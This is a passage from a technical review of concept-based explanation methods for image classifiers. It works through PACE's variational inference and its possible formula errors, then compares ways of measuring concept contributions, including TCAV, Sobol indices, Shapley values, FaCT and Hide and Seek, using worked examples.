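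The third step weights the patches by attention. In a topic model, a word that occurs three times counts three times. PACE instead gives each patch a virtual count, which is its attention weight multiplied by a constant J. Wang and colleagues use J = 197, which matches the 196 patches plus the class token. A patch with an attention weight of 0.2 counts as 39.4 patches, and a patch with the average weight of 1/197 counts as one. The count doesn't have to be a whole number because it only multiplies the logarithm of the patch's probability. In VALC, this weighting means that words like "the" and "a" count for little, because BERT tends to give them lower attention weights.

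The fourth step uses the average of the patch concepts, z̄ = (1/J) Σ_j z_j, where each z_j is a list with a 1 for the patch's concept and zeros elsewhere. The probability of class n is

p(ŷ = n) = exp(η_n · z̄) / Σ_i exp(η_i · z̄)

The vector η_n contains one learned weight per concept. Together these weights form a small classifier inside PACE that imitates the transformer. Its target ŷ is the class the transformer predicts, even when that differs from the image's true class.

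For the fifth step, Wang and colleagues create a perturbed copy of each image and compare the average concepts of the copy, z̄′, with those of the original:

p(y_s = 1) = exp(β · (z̄ ∘ z̄′)) / Σ_f exp(β · (z̄ ∘ z̄_f))

Here ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, β contains one learned weight per concept, and f runs over other images. The value is high when the original image's concepts are more similar to those of its perturbed copy than to those of other images. This rewards concepts that survive the perturbation, which is desirable if the perturbation leaves the concepts in place. If it crops out the hummingbird's throat, "red throat" should disappear from the copy's explanation, but the value still rewards PACE for giving the two images similar concepts.

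### Inferring the concepts of one image

PACE needs the probability of every possible θ and every assignment of concepts to patches, given what the transformer computed. Calculating this exactly is infeasible because, with 100 concepts and 197 patches, there are 100¹⁹⁷ possible assignments.

Variational inference approximates the exact answer with a simpler distribution, adjusted to be as close to it as possible. PACE uses a Dirichlet distribution with parameters γ for θ, and a separate list of probabilities φ_j for each patch j. φ_jk is the estimated probability that patch j belongs to concept k. In this approximation, θ and all the patch concepts are independent of each other, although they are linked in PACE's generative model.

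The adjustment maximizes an objective called the evidence lower bound, which has three terms:

L = L_e + L_f + L_s

L_e rewards concepts whose Gaussians give the patch embeddings a high probability. It also contains penalties that keep γ close to the prior and each patch's φ close to the image's overall mixture. L_f is the log-probability that PACE's small classifier gives to the transformer's label. L_s is the log-probability that the perturbed copy matches the original. For L_f and L_s, PACE replaces the unknown z̄ with the average of the patch probabilities, φ̄ = (1/J) Σ_j φ_j.

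Setting the derivatives of L to zero leads Wang and colleagues to two update formulas. The one for the patch probabilities is

φ_jk ∝ |Σ_k|^(−1/2) × exp[ Ψ(γ_k) − Ψ(Σ_i γ_i) − ½ a_j (e_j − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (e_j − μ_k) + (F_k + S_k)/J ]

PACE then rescales the values so that they sum to one over the concepts. Each part of the formula has a separate role:

- Ψ is the digamma function, which behaves like a logarithm for large inputs. Ψ(γ_k) favors concepts that are already common in the image.
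- The product of vectors and matrices is the squared distance between the patch embedding and the concept's center, measured relative to the spread of the cloud. A patch far from the center gets a low probability.
- F_k comes from the label. It is the weight of concept k for the predicted class minus the average of its weights for all classes, where likely classes count more.
- S_k comes from the comparison with the perturbed copy.

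The Dirichlet parameters have a shorter formula:

γ_k = α_k + Σ_j φ_jk a_j

For a new image, PACE keeps the concepts' means and covariances fixed, starts with initial values of φ and γ, and alternates between the two formulas until the values settle. The concept distribution is then roughly γ rescaled to sum to one:

θ_k ≈ γ_k / Σ_i γ_i

F_k contains ŷ, so the label is an input to its own explanation, even for test images. This matters when researchers judge θ by how well a classifier can recover the label from it, as Wang and colleagues do. The label's direct effect on a single patch should be small. If the weights η stay between −1 and 1, as a proof in the same work assumes, the label term changes the odds between two concepts by at most about 2% per update when J = 197. But the total effect on θ could be larger, because the term pushes every patch in the same direction and the updates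 repeat.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has four patches and the vocabulary has three concepts, "flower", "water" and "red throat". After some rounds of updates, the patch probabilities are as follows.

| Patch | Attention | Virtual count (4 × attention) | Flower | Water | Red throat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
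| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The prior α is 0.1 for each concept. With the virtual counts of the generative story, the parameter for "flower" is

γ_flower = 0.1 + 1.6 × 0.9 + 1.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.58

The same calculation gives 1.18 for "water" and 0.54 for "red throat". The three values sum to 4.3, and dividing each by this total gives θ = (0.60, 0.27, 0.13).

The plain average of the patch probabilities is φ̄ = (0.45, 0.30, 0.25). Attention lowers the share of "red throat" from 0.25 in φ̄ to 0.13 in θ because the patch that shows the throat has the lowest attention weight. PACE reports θ, but its small classifier uses φ̄ to predict the label.

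The values of γ also affect the next update of φ. If a fifth patch is so blurred that all three Gaussians fit its embedding equally well, and the label and the perturbed copy favor no concept either, only Ψ(γ_k) distinguishes the concepts. The patch then gets φ = (0.70, 0.24, 0.06), which is more lopsided than θ. This is how PACE produces explanations with few concepts, but it also means that an unclear patch of the throat is likely to get "flower" as its main concept in an image full of flowers.

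### The missing factor and the weight of the prior

The example multiplied attention by the number of patches, as the generative story requires. The printed formula for γ omits this factor in both the main text and the appendix. Without it, the example gives γ = (0.72, 0.37, 0.21) and θ = (0.55, 0.28, 0.16).

Differentiating the written-out version of L_e gives γ_k = α_k + Σ_j φ_jk, in which every patch counts once, rather than the formula the appendix presents as the result. This is because attention in that version multiplies only the term for the patch embeddings, not the term that connects the patch concepts to θ. Counting every patch once also fits a literal reading of the recipe, where each patch draws its concept only once, however many times it draws its embedding.

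| Weight of patch j in γ | Where it comes from | θ in the example |
|---|---|---|
| J × a_j | Attention as a virtual count | (0.60, 0.27, 0.13) |
| a_j | The printed formula for γ | (0.55, 0.28, 0.16) |
| 1 | The written-out objective in the appendix | (0.44, 0.30, 0.26) |

VALC's formula for γ includes the virtual count, which Wang and colleagues say can be 1 for every word, attention times a fixed length, or attention rescaled so that the counts sum to the document's true length. PACE's formula may therefore omit the factor J by accident, but the formulas alone don't show which version produced the published results.

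The factor determines how much the prior matters. If N is the sum of the patch weights, α₀ is the sum of the prior parameters and s_k is concept k's share of the weighted patches, then

θ_k = (α_k + N s_k) / (α₀ + N)

The prior accounts for a fraction α₀ / (α₀ + N) of θ. In the example, this is 7% with the factor J, since N = 4, and 23% without it, since N = 1. The gap is much wider at the size of a real explanation. With 100 concepts and a prior of 0.1 for each, α₀ is 10, and the prior accounts for 5% of θ with the factor and 91% without it. A concept that covered the entire image would get a share of 0.95 with the factor and only 0.10 without it.

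Wang and colleagues don't report which α they used, but their results narrow it down. On a dataset of simple colored images, an average of 97% of the entries in θ were below 0.001. If all 100 concepts have the same prior, this requires each α_k to be below about 0.22 with the factor J, or about 0.0011 without it. Implementing PACE from the printed formulas with a common value such as 0.1 would give nearly flat distributions, which carry little information about the image.

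The same factor is missing from the formula for φ. Suppose a patch has an average attention weight of 1/197, and its embedding's log-probability is 10 higher under "red throat" than under "flower". With a virtual count of one, this evidence favors "red throat" by about 22,000 to 1. If the difference is multiplied by the attention weight alone, the evidence favors "red throat" by only 1.05 to 1. The omission would matter less if the differences in log-probability were in the hundreds, which is plausible for vectors of 768 numbers.

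### Learning the concepts

So far the concepts' means and covariances were given. PACE learns them from a training set by alternating between two tasks. It first updates φ and γ for every image, and then recomputes each concept from all the patches in the dataset:

μ_k = Σ φ_jk a_j e_j / Σ φ_jk a_j

Σ_k = Σ φ_jk a_j (e_j − μ_k)(e_j − μ_k)ᵀ / Σ φ_jk a_j

The sums run over all patches of all training images. The center of a concept is a weighted average of patch embeddings. A patch gets more weight if it is more likely to belong to the concept and if the class token attends to it more. The factor J has no direct effect here because it would cancel between the numerator and the denominator.

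All the classes in a dataset share these concepts, unlike CRAFT's. People name concept k by looking at the patches whose embeddings are closest to μ_k.

The covariances are the hardest part to estimate. For vectors of 768 numbers, each Σ_k has 295,296 distinct entries, so 100 concepts have about 30 million. If only a few hundred patches belong to a concept, its covariance matrix is close to singular and can't be reliably inverted, as the formula for φ requires. In the appendix on VALC, Wang and colleagues address this by adding a prior on the means and covariances, which keeps the estimates away from extreme values. PACE's published formulas include no such prior.

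### What the mutual-information theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues support PACE with a theorem about mutual information. The mutual information I(x; y) measures how much knowing x reduces the uncertainty about y. It is zero if the two are unrelated and can never be negative. The theorem states that

L ≤ I(e; θ, φ) + I(ŷ; φ) + I(φ; φ′) + C

Here e stands for the patch embeddings, φ′ for the patch probabilities of the perturbed copy, and C for a constant. The inequality shows that the sum of the three mutual informations is at least L − C, so a higher L raises the guaranteed minimum. But the gap between the sum and L − C can vary, so the explanation with the highest L may not have the most information. The inequality therefore doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that maximizing L is equivalent to maximizing the sum.

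For the label, even the guaranteed minimum is nearly trivial. L_f is the logarithm of a probability, so it is at most zero, and I(ŷ; φ) is always at least zero. The inequality for this part would therefore hold even if the concepts had nothing to do with the label. The proof in the appendix has the same weakness, because it bounds L_f by a sum that always equals 1 and then absorbs the difference into the constant.

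A standard result in information theory gives a more useful bound. Averaged over the images, I(ŷ; φ) is at least H(ŷ) + L_f, where H(ŷ) is the entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are. With 102 equally common flower species, H(ŷ) is 4.62. If PACE's small classifier gave the transformer's label an average log-probability of −1, the concepts would carry at least 3.62 of a possible 4.62 units of information about the label.

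Even that would not show that the transformer used the concepts, as with the ponds in the hummingbird photographs. Some of the information may come from the label itself, since PACE uses the label to compute φ. Mutual information also doesn't depend on what the concepts are called, so swapping the names "red throat" and "flower" throughout the vocabulary would leave every term in the theorem unchanged.

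### What θ means

If attention enters γ as intended, then apart from the prior, θ_k is the attention-weighted share of patches that PACE assigns to concept k. Like any concept distribution, θ doesn't give the probability that each concept is present, and attention can change a concept's share even when what is visible stays the same. For example, a red throat that covers 8 of 196 patches has a share of 4% if all patches get equal attention, but 18% if each throat patch gets five times as much as every other patch. Like softmax scores, θ also can't show that none of the concepts is present, because PACE has to assign every patch to some concept.

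θ is not a measure of contribution either. It can't be negative, so it can't show that a concept lowered the output for a class. Attention doesn't fix this. In the worked example, attention raised the share of "flower" from 0.45 to 0.60, and it would have done so whether the flower patches raised the class's logit, lowered it or left it unchanged. An attention weight determines how much of a patch's content enters the class token, but the effect on the logit also depends on what that content is.

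Patch embeddings may even have no effect on the prediction at the point where an explainer takes them. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), which tests another method of extracting concepts, reports that removing concepts from a vision transformer's patch embeddings barely changes the logits, because the classification head uses the class token, which still carries the information from the original computation. If PACE uses the patch embeddings from the final layer, changing them could not alter the prediction. They may still be a good record of what the transformer computed earlier, but θ can't show which parts of that record affected the prediction.

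Multiplying concept k's entry in φ̄ by its weight in η for "hummingbird" gives the concept's contribution to a logit of PACE's small classifier, not of the transformer. Even when the two classifiers predict the same label, the concept may contribute differently to each prediction.

Unlike most concept scores, θ comes with an estimate of its uncertainty, because the Dirichlet distribution gives a spread for each share. In the worked example, the share of "flower" is 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.21. With 197 patches in the same proportions, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.03. This estimate is probably too small, because PACE treats the patches as independent evidence, even though neighboring patches often show the same object and the transformer's layers have mixed their contents.

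θ contains no information about location. If someone shuffled the patches, each with its embedding and attention weight, θ would stay the same. The patch probabilities φ do have positions, so they can be drawn as a concept map.

### Checks on colors and flowers

Wang and colleagues tested whether PACE finds the right concepts in images whose content they controlled. They generated 2,000 images, each from a grid of 2 × 2 pixels. The pixels were red, yellow or black in one class and green, blue or black in the other. They enlarged each grid to 224 × 224 pixels with gradual transitions between the colors and added random noise. They used 1,600 images for training and 400 for testing.

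The four top concepts matched the four colors. For each concept, the three patches closest to its center all had the same color. In one test image that was mostly blue with some green, PACE gave high shares to the blue and green concepts, and it assigned a blue patch to the blue concept and a green patch to the green one.

This is better evidence than recovering the class would be. Blue and green belong to the same class, so PACE can't use the label it receives as an input to determine which patch is blue. But the researchers show the match only through selected examples. They don't report how often a patch's top concept had the right color across the 400 test images, or how close the shares in θ came to the true proportions. Both would have been easy to calculate, because they generated the colors. A fair comparison would weight the colored areas by attention, as θ does.

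The check is also incomplete, because the figure covers only four of PACE's 100 concepts. The images are made of four colors and black, and the examples don't show which concepts PACE assigned to the black patches or whether any of the other concepts also represent one of the four colors.

Color may also be an unusually easy test. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, concepts defined by color or texture, such as "yellow peel", were easier to locate in a vision transformer than others, although the maps were diffuse overall. That result comes from a different method, but PACE may likewise do worse on "long bill" than on "blue".

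The second check used photographs of 102 kinds of flowers, 7,169 for training and 1,020 for testing. For a photograph of a pincushion flower, PACE gave high shares to two concepts, which the researchers identified as "green stem/leaves" and "purple petal". It assigned a patch at the top of the picture to the stem and leaves and a patch in the middle to the petal. For these displays, the researchers averaged φ over blocks of 2 × 2 patches to make the patches easier to see and reduce noise.

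Both assignments look right, but again they are only examples, and the researchers named the concepts themselves by looking at the five patches closest to each concept's center. They didn't compare the concepts with labels from other people. The examples show that PACE can separate petals from leaves in some photographs, but they don't show how often it fails.

The researchers make a stronger claim about the bird photographs in CUB. They call the top three concepts for the black-footed albatross, "ocean background", "brown feather" and "long wing", crucial for classifying the bird. The patches are evidence that albatross photographs often include the ocean, but they don't show that the transformer relies on it.

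### Limits and later methods

Wang and colleagues name two limitations. The first is that people must set the number of concepts, K, in advance. In preliminary tests, smaller values missed significant concepts and larger ones produced redundant ones, so the researchers used 100 for every dataset. They suggest that a future version could determine K automatically.

An explanation can be short even when the vocabulary of concepts is poor. The researchers imagine three images, each with a single concept of its own, and a fourth concept whose center is the average of the other three. Every image's θ has only one entry above zero, but the fourth concept is useless, which someone reading the explanations one at a time would never notice.

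PACE's other limitation is that it requires access to the transformer's embeddings and attention weights, so it cannot explain models offered only as an online service. The researchers see this requirement as an advantage because it lets PACE describe a model's internal computation and not just its output.

*ConceptVAE* (2025), a later probabilistic method that learns concepts from ultrasound images of the heart, samples a concept for each location on a grid. Its prior reserves one concept for the background outside the scanned area and makes the others equally likely inside it. Training also penalizes changes of concept between neighboring locations, so that a concept covers a whole anatomical structure instead of scattered spots. PACE has no such penalty because its objective doesn't depend on where the patches are.

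*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) still assigns each part of an image to one of several clusters, here learned prototypes, using variational inference. Each prototype has a separate probability for every concept, and these probabilities don't have to sum to one. A single part of a bird can therefore be "red", "feathered" and "shiny" at the same time, whereas in PACE the three concepts would have to share the patch's total probability of one.

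When people have labeled some examples, a model can directly estimate whether a concept is present. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) does this with Gaussian processes, which predict a concept for a new image from its similarity to the labeled ones and also give a variance. The probabilities are meant to be calibrated, so about 70% of predictions made with a probability of 0.7 should be correct. The probabilities for the possible values of one concept, such as the colors of a throat, sum to one, but those for separate concepts don't have to.

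*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) extends the analogy with topic models beyond PACE and VALC to the SAEs that now supply many concept vocabularies.

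## How much did each concept contribute to the prediction?

A concept's share in PACE's θ is not its contribution to the prediction, although Tokas and colleagues' comparison table lists PACE among the methods that attribute a single prediction to concepts. A concept can score high and contribute nothing, like "water" in the hummingbird photograph. Measuring a contribution also requires knowing how the output responds to the concept.

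There are several ways to estimate how much a concept contributed to a prediction. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) shows that measures of concept importance are implicitly attribution methods, the techniques that produce saliency maps. These measures work on concept scores instead of pixels and have some of the same weaknesses, such as noisy gradients and the need to decide what a missing input looks like.

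### Score times class weight

The simplest measure is the one from the hummingbird table, concept k's score times its weight for class c:

C_k = w_ck × s_k

In a simple CBM, these contributions and a constant add up exactly to the logit, and calculating them takes no further runs of the network. But Hossain and colleagues call the class weights of a CBM coarse attributions, because a weighted sum can't represent a concept that matters only in combination with another.

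Even an exact contribution depends on what a score of zero means. The score of 0.8 for "red throat" and its weight of 4.0 gave a contribution of 3.2. Suppose the average score across all images is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A CBM that standardizes its scores would give this photograph a score of 2 and need a weight of 1.2 to produce the same logit. The contribution would then be 2.4, and the other 0.8 would move into the constant. The contribution of 3.2 is measured relative to a photograph with no red throat, and 2.4 is measured relative to one with an average "red throat" score.

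### Measures for nonlinear models

Most networks have several nonlinear layers after the one where an explainer finds the concepts, so there is no fixed class weight. The gradient can replace it locally. Let h_c be the part of the network that turns the activation vector a into the logit of class c, and let v_k be the direction of concept k. The directional derivative is

D_k = ∇h_c(a) · v_k

D_k is the rate at which the logit would rise if the activations moved slightly in the concept's direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced this measure along with the CAV, and called the method TCAV (testing with CAVs). To describe a whole class, TCAV reports the share of its images for which D_k is positive. A concept that raises the logit by a tiny amount in every image therefore gets the maximum score of 1. For a single image, D_k itself can serve as the score. Concept Gradient, a variant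 from 2023, drops the assumption that a concept is one fixed direction. Tokas and colleagues describe it as better suited to single images.

The derivative describes a small hypothetical change, so it can be large for a concept that the image doesn't contain. The "yellow breast" concept had a weight of −3 and a score of 0, so its derivative is −3 but its contribution is 0. The derivative can help researchers find encoded absences, but it doesn't account for this photograph's logit. In their work on CRAFT, Fel and colleagues also object that neural network gradients are noisy, especially in layers farther from the output. Tokas and colleagues add that D_k depends on the example images used to compute the CAV, so using different examples changes D_k even if the classifier stays the same.

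Some recent methods ignore the sign of the gradient. In the model of Hossain and colleagues, each concept has its own vector of features, and its importance is the sum of the absolute derivatives of the class probability with respect to those features. Taking absolute values hides whether the concept raised or lowered the probability. The score also shrinks as the model becomes more confident. With two classes, the derivative of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the difference between the logits. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but only 0.008 at 99.15%, the model's confidence in the paper's melanoma example. The factor doesn't change the ranking of concepts within an image, but it would make comparisons of their importance across images misleading.

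CRAFT varies the concept scores over a wide range instead of taking a derivative at one point. Fel and colleagues were concerned that concepts that make sense to people may not be the ones a classifier uses, so they wanted a measure based on the classifier's output. They multiply each concept score u_k by a random number M_k between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations and record the output:

Y = h_c((M ∘ u)W)

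The total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis, is

S_k = E[Var(Y | M₋ₖ)] / Var(Y)

M₋ₖ is all the multipliers except M_k. The numerator is the average variance that remains when every other multiplier is held fixed, so the index includes the concept's separate effect and its effects in combination with others. CRAFT uses the index to rank the concepts of a class, but the same calculation works for one image.

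A Sobol index measures a concept's share of the variance in the logit, not its share of the logit itself. In the hummingbird example, "red throat" accounts for 75% of the logit and "long bill" for 25%, but their indices are 0.90 and 0.10 because variance depends on the squares of the contributions. The index also has no sign, so a concept that lowered the logit by 3.2 would get the same 0.90.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, considers every order in which the concepts could be added and averages the gain from adding concept k. If v(S) is the logit when only the concepts in the set S are present, then

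φ_k = Σ_S [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't include k. The values of all the concepts add up to the difference between the logit with every concept present and the logit with none. Calculating the values exactly requires 2^K runs of the network. That is 64 runs for CRAFT's six chain-saw concepts, but it is impossible for an SAE with thousands of concepts, so explainers with large vocabularies have to estimate the values by sampling.

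The most direct measure removes one concept from the activations and records how far the logit falls:

R_k = h_c(a) − h_c(a without concept k)

The following table shows all five measures for the bottleneck example, where the logit is linear. N is the number of random designs used to estimate the Sobol indices.

| Measure | Water | Red throat | Long bill | Yellow breast | Runs for K concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
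| Score × weight | 0 | 3.2 | 1.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | −3.0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Total Sobol index | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | About N × K |
| Shapley value | 0 | 3.2 | 1.05 | 0 | 2^K |
| Removal | 0 | 3.2 | 1.05 | 0 | K + 1 |

Score times weight, Shapley values and removal agree here only because the logit is linear. Now suppose that "red throat" and "green back" interact. Under one rule, either concept alone raises the logit by 3, and having both adds nothing more. Under another rule, the logit rises by 3 only if both are present. If m₁ and m₂ run from 0 (removed) to 1 (intact), the logit is 3(m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂) under the first rule and 3m₁m₂ under the second. Both concepts are intact in the image, and both get the same score:

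| Rule | Gradient | Removal | Shapley value | Total Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either concept is enough | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| Both concepts are needed | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.57 |

Removing the concepts one at a time makes both look irrelevant when either one is enough. When both are needed, their removal scores add up to 6, although together they raise the logit by only 3. Shapley values always add up to the combined effect, but they are the same in both cases, as are the Sobol indices.

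### What it means to remove a concept

Removing a concept from an activation vector is harder than setting a score to zero, because concept directions usually overlap. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to remove a concept.

Ortho erases a concept by replacing the activations with the closest vector that has zero projection on that concept and unchanged projections on all the others. Suppose the activations are (2, 1) and the vocabulary has two concepts, with directions (1, 0) for "red throat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "green back". Deleting the part of the vector that points toward "red throat" leaves (0, 1), but this also lowers the projection on "green back" from 2 to 0.8. Ortho produces (0, 2.5), which keeps that projection at 2. If the class logit were equal to the second activation,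 simple deletion would leave it at 1, while Ortho would raise it to 2.5. The contribution of "red throat", measured as the drop in the logit, would be 0 with simple deletion and −1.5 with Ortho.

LEACE, an earlier method, learns from labeled examples how to change the activations as little as possible so that no linear classifier can detect the concept. SPLiCE rebuilds the activations as a sum of a few concept directions, leaving out the unwanted one. The rebuilt vector can differ from the original even if nothing is left out. For VGG19, an older image classifier, this difference alone changed the prediction so often that Canizales and colleagues stopped using SPLiCE on that network. Any measured drop would have combined the concept's effect with the reconstruction error.

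Fel and colleagues tested their Sobol indices on more than 100,000 images by deleting concepts in order of importance and recording how the classifier's output changed. They also did the reverse, adding concepts back starting with the most important. The output changed faster when they ranked concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score. They found the same with other ways of extracting concepts, such as principal component analysis.

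### FaCT's exact decomposition

FaCT (Parchami-Araghi et al., NeurIPS 2025) is a classifier whose logits can be split exactly into concept contributions. It consists of B-cos layers, which are designed to allow this split, with an SAE inserted between two of them. The later layers receive only the activations that the SAE rebuilds from its concept scores, so the concepts are part of the computation.

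A B-cos unit with input x and weight vector ŵ computes

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

The weight vector has length 1, and the unit adds no constant. B is a fixed number greater than 1, so the output falls when the input points in a different direction from the weights. Suppose B = 2, ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 4). The two vectors point the same way, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5.

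For a given input, the cosine is just a number, and multiplying it into ŵ gives a set of effective weights. The output is then the effective weights times the input. A stack of such layers has the same property, because multiplying their effective weight matrices together gives a single matrix. The SAE fits in as well. Its ReLU multiplies each number by 1 or 0, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed all its constants. The logit of class c is therefore

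L_c = Σ_k C_k, with C_k = Σ_j w̃_jk u_jk

where u_jk is the score of concept k at position j in the image and w̃_jk is its effective weight for class c. A constant anywhere in this part of the network would add an amount to the logit that belonged to no concept. In one example, a "yellow" concept from an early layer accounts for 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". The same method can split one concept's activation into contributions from concepts in earlier layers. An early "curve" concept, for instance, provides 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept.

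The contributions add up exactly to the output, but they don't measure how much the output would fall if a concept were missing. If the inputs 3 and 4 in the example are the scores of two concepts, their contributions are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Removing the first concept leaves an input of (0, 4). The cosine falls to 0.8 and the output falls from 5 to 2.56, a drop of 2.44 instead of 1.8. The extra 0.64 comes from the second concept, whose effective weight has also fallen.

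Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested FaCT's contributions experimentally on 50 ImageNet classes with eight images each. They ranked the concepts in three ways, by contribution, by Sobol index and by gradient. They then deleted the concepts in each order and recorded the logit of the predicted class and the overall accuracy. In both the DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 versions of FaCT, the logit and the accuracy fell fastest when concepts were deleted in order of contribution. The advantage was largest in the earlier layers, where more nonlinear computation lies between the concepts and the output.

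The comparison with Sobol indices is less fair than the comparison with gradients. CRAFT estimates the indices with 32 random designs for a few concepts per class. FaCT has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, so the researchers were limited to four designs, which still required more than 32,000 runs of the network per image. Indices estimated from four designs are likely to be noisy. Sobol indices also have no sign, so a concept that lowers the logit can rank near the top, and deleting it raises the logit. The test shows that FaCT's contributions are a better guide than the Sobol estimates users could realistically calculate for so many concepts, but a more precise estimate might have done better.

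In the early layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. The researchers traced this to a small set of concepts that are active in every image and contribute to every decision. They suspect that these concepts represent the average activation, which the SAE needs to rebuild any image. This is plausible because FaCT's SAE lacks the constants in which an ordinary SAE can store the average. When the researchers repeated the test without deleting these concepts, the sudden collapse disappeared, and ranking concepts by contribution still worked best. Such a concept can account for part of the logit in an explanation without giving the reader any information specific to the image.

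FaCT is less accurate than the same B-cos networks without an SAE, by less than 3 percentage points on ImageNet and less than 1 point on CUB. The SAE adds little computing time. DenseNet-121 takes 108 to 112 seconds to classify 50,000 images with it and 104 seconds without it. More seriously, the decomposition applies only to FaCT. To explain an existing classifier, a user would have to replace it with a B-cos network, which may have learned to use different concepts. Exact contributions also don't guarantee understandable concepts, and participants in FaCT's user study gave some of its concepts low ratings.

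FaCT uses the same concepts for all classes, so it can show why a model confuses two classes. In one example, the model labeled a picture of basketball as volleyball. Concepts resembling balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs contributed to both logits, while one other concept contributed only to "volleyball" and a different one only to "basketball". A concept affects the choice between the two classes only through the difference between its two contributions, but the example shows each contribution as a percentage of all the positive contributions to its own class. Equal percentages would therefore mean equal amounts only if the two totals were the same.

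### Hide and Seek: removing the concept from the image

Many commercial classifiers are available only through an online service that returns predictions, so an explainer can't see their activations. Tokas and colleagues designed Hide and Seek, published in October 2026, for this case. Its score for a single image is the drop in probability when the concept is hidden:

C_k = p_c(x) − p_c(x without concept k)

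The method uses SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to find the concept. It compares each patch's vector with the vector of a phrase such as "a photo of a person smiling" and hides the patches whose similarity is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, usually about 7% of all patches. It tries seven ways of filling them, including black, white, blur, random noise and reversed colors, and keeps the version in which the change to the whole image's SigLIP vector aligns most closely with the concept's direction.

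The threshold causes a problem for explanations of single images. In the main description, the method calculates the mean from the image's own patches, so some patches usually exceed the threshold even if the concept is absent. In the hummingbird photograph, a search for "long bill" would hide roughly 14 of 196 patches, perhaps including the red throat. The appendix instead describes a mean over many images that show the concept, which would reduce the problem because an image without the concept might have no patch above the threshold.

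For its global scores, the method divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops, so that concepts with inconsistent effects rank lower. This can be misleading. If hiding a concept lowers the probability by 0.4 in half of the images and has no effect in the others, the score is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1. A concept with an average drop of only 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 would score 2 and rank higher.

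Tokas and colleagues tested the global scores on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes. They trained three kinds of classifier on each. Their ground truth for each concept was the average drop in probability when they blacked out its region in 100 images. They took the CelebA regions from existing annotations of facial parts but had to generate the COCO-Stuff regions with Grounded-SAM, a model that outlines objects named in a text.

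They compared Hide and Seek with TCAV and with post-hoc CBMs, which train a separate CBM to imitate the classifier and use its class weights as contributions. The table shows each method's rank correlation with the ground truth, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship. For post-hoc CBMs, each column shows the best of three versions.

| Method | CelebA: ResNet-18 | CelebA: ViT | CelebA: ConvNeXt | COCO: ResNet-18 | COCO: ViT | COCO: ConvNeXt |
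|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Hide and Seek ranks first in every column, but its correlations on COCO-Stuff are weak, and its lead over the best post-hoc CBM is small for ConvNeXt. The results also depend on the model that finds the concepts. With CLIP in place of SigLIP, the best correlation on CelebA for ResNet-18 was 0.41. Hide and Seek is fast once it has prepared the masked images. Explaining a second classifier with the same images and concepts took 6 to 11 seconds, while TCAV needed about 6 minutes because it had to start over.

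Tokas and colleagues computed a separate drop for every image to build their ground truth, but they don't report any correlation for single images. They sorted images by score for four class-concept pairs and looked at the top three and bottom three. For the class "attractive" with "eyeglasses" or "blond hair", both Hide and Seek and TCAV put images with the concept at the top. Only Hide and Seek did so for "apple" with "black" and "skateboard" with "blurry". This tests only whether the scores reflect the concept's presence in an image. A program that detected eyeglasses and ignored the classifier would pass, so the image-level contributions remain largely untested.

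### Can one mask check another?

The comparison favors Hide and Seek because the ground truth also comes from masking. A high correlation requires SigLIP to find roughly the same regions as the annotations and the different fills to have similar effects. If covering part of an image distorts the prediction in a way unrelated to the concept, the Hide and Seek score and the ground truth both contain the distortion and still agree. TCAV instead measures the response to a small change in the activations, so its low correlation doesn't prove it wrong.

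Tokas and colleagues address this objection with an experiment that doesn't use masks as ground truth. They added a solid block of color to a fraction of the training images, with a different color for each class, and trained a new classifier for each fraction from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The more images had the block, the more a classifier could rely on it instead of on real concepts, so a good attribution method should give the real concepts smaller scores on average.

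Hide and Seek's average score followed this pattern, with correlations of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. No version of the post-hoc CBM had a positive correlation on both datasets. The paper is inconsistent about what it correlated with the scores. According to the text, it was the accuracy on images without the block at four fractions. According to the table's caption, it was the gap between the accuracy without and with the block at 11 fractions. The reported significance levels are consistent with 11 data points but would be impossible with four.

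This partly answers the objection, since the color block provides independent evidence of what the classifier relies on. But the experiment tests only the average over all the concepts, not whether Hide and Seek ranks "smiling" and "blond hair" correctly. A classifier that relies on the block may also react less to the loss of any other part of the image, so hiding random patches might produce a similar correlation and would have been a useful control. Hossain and colleagues include random deletions when they test their own ranking of concepts.

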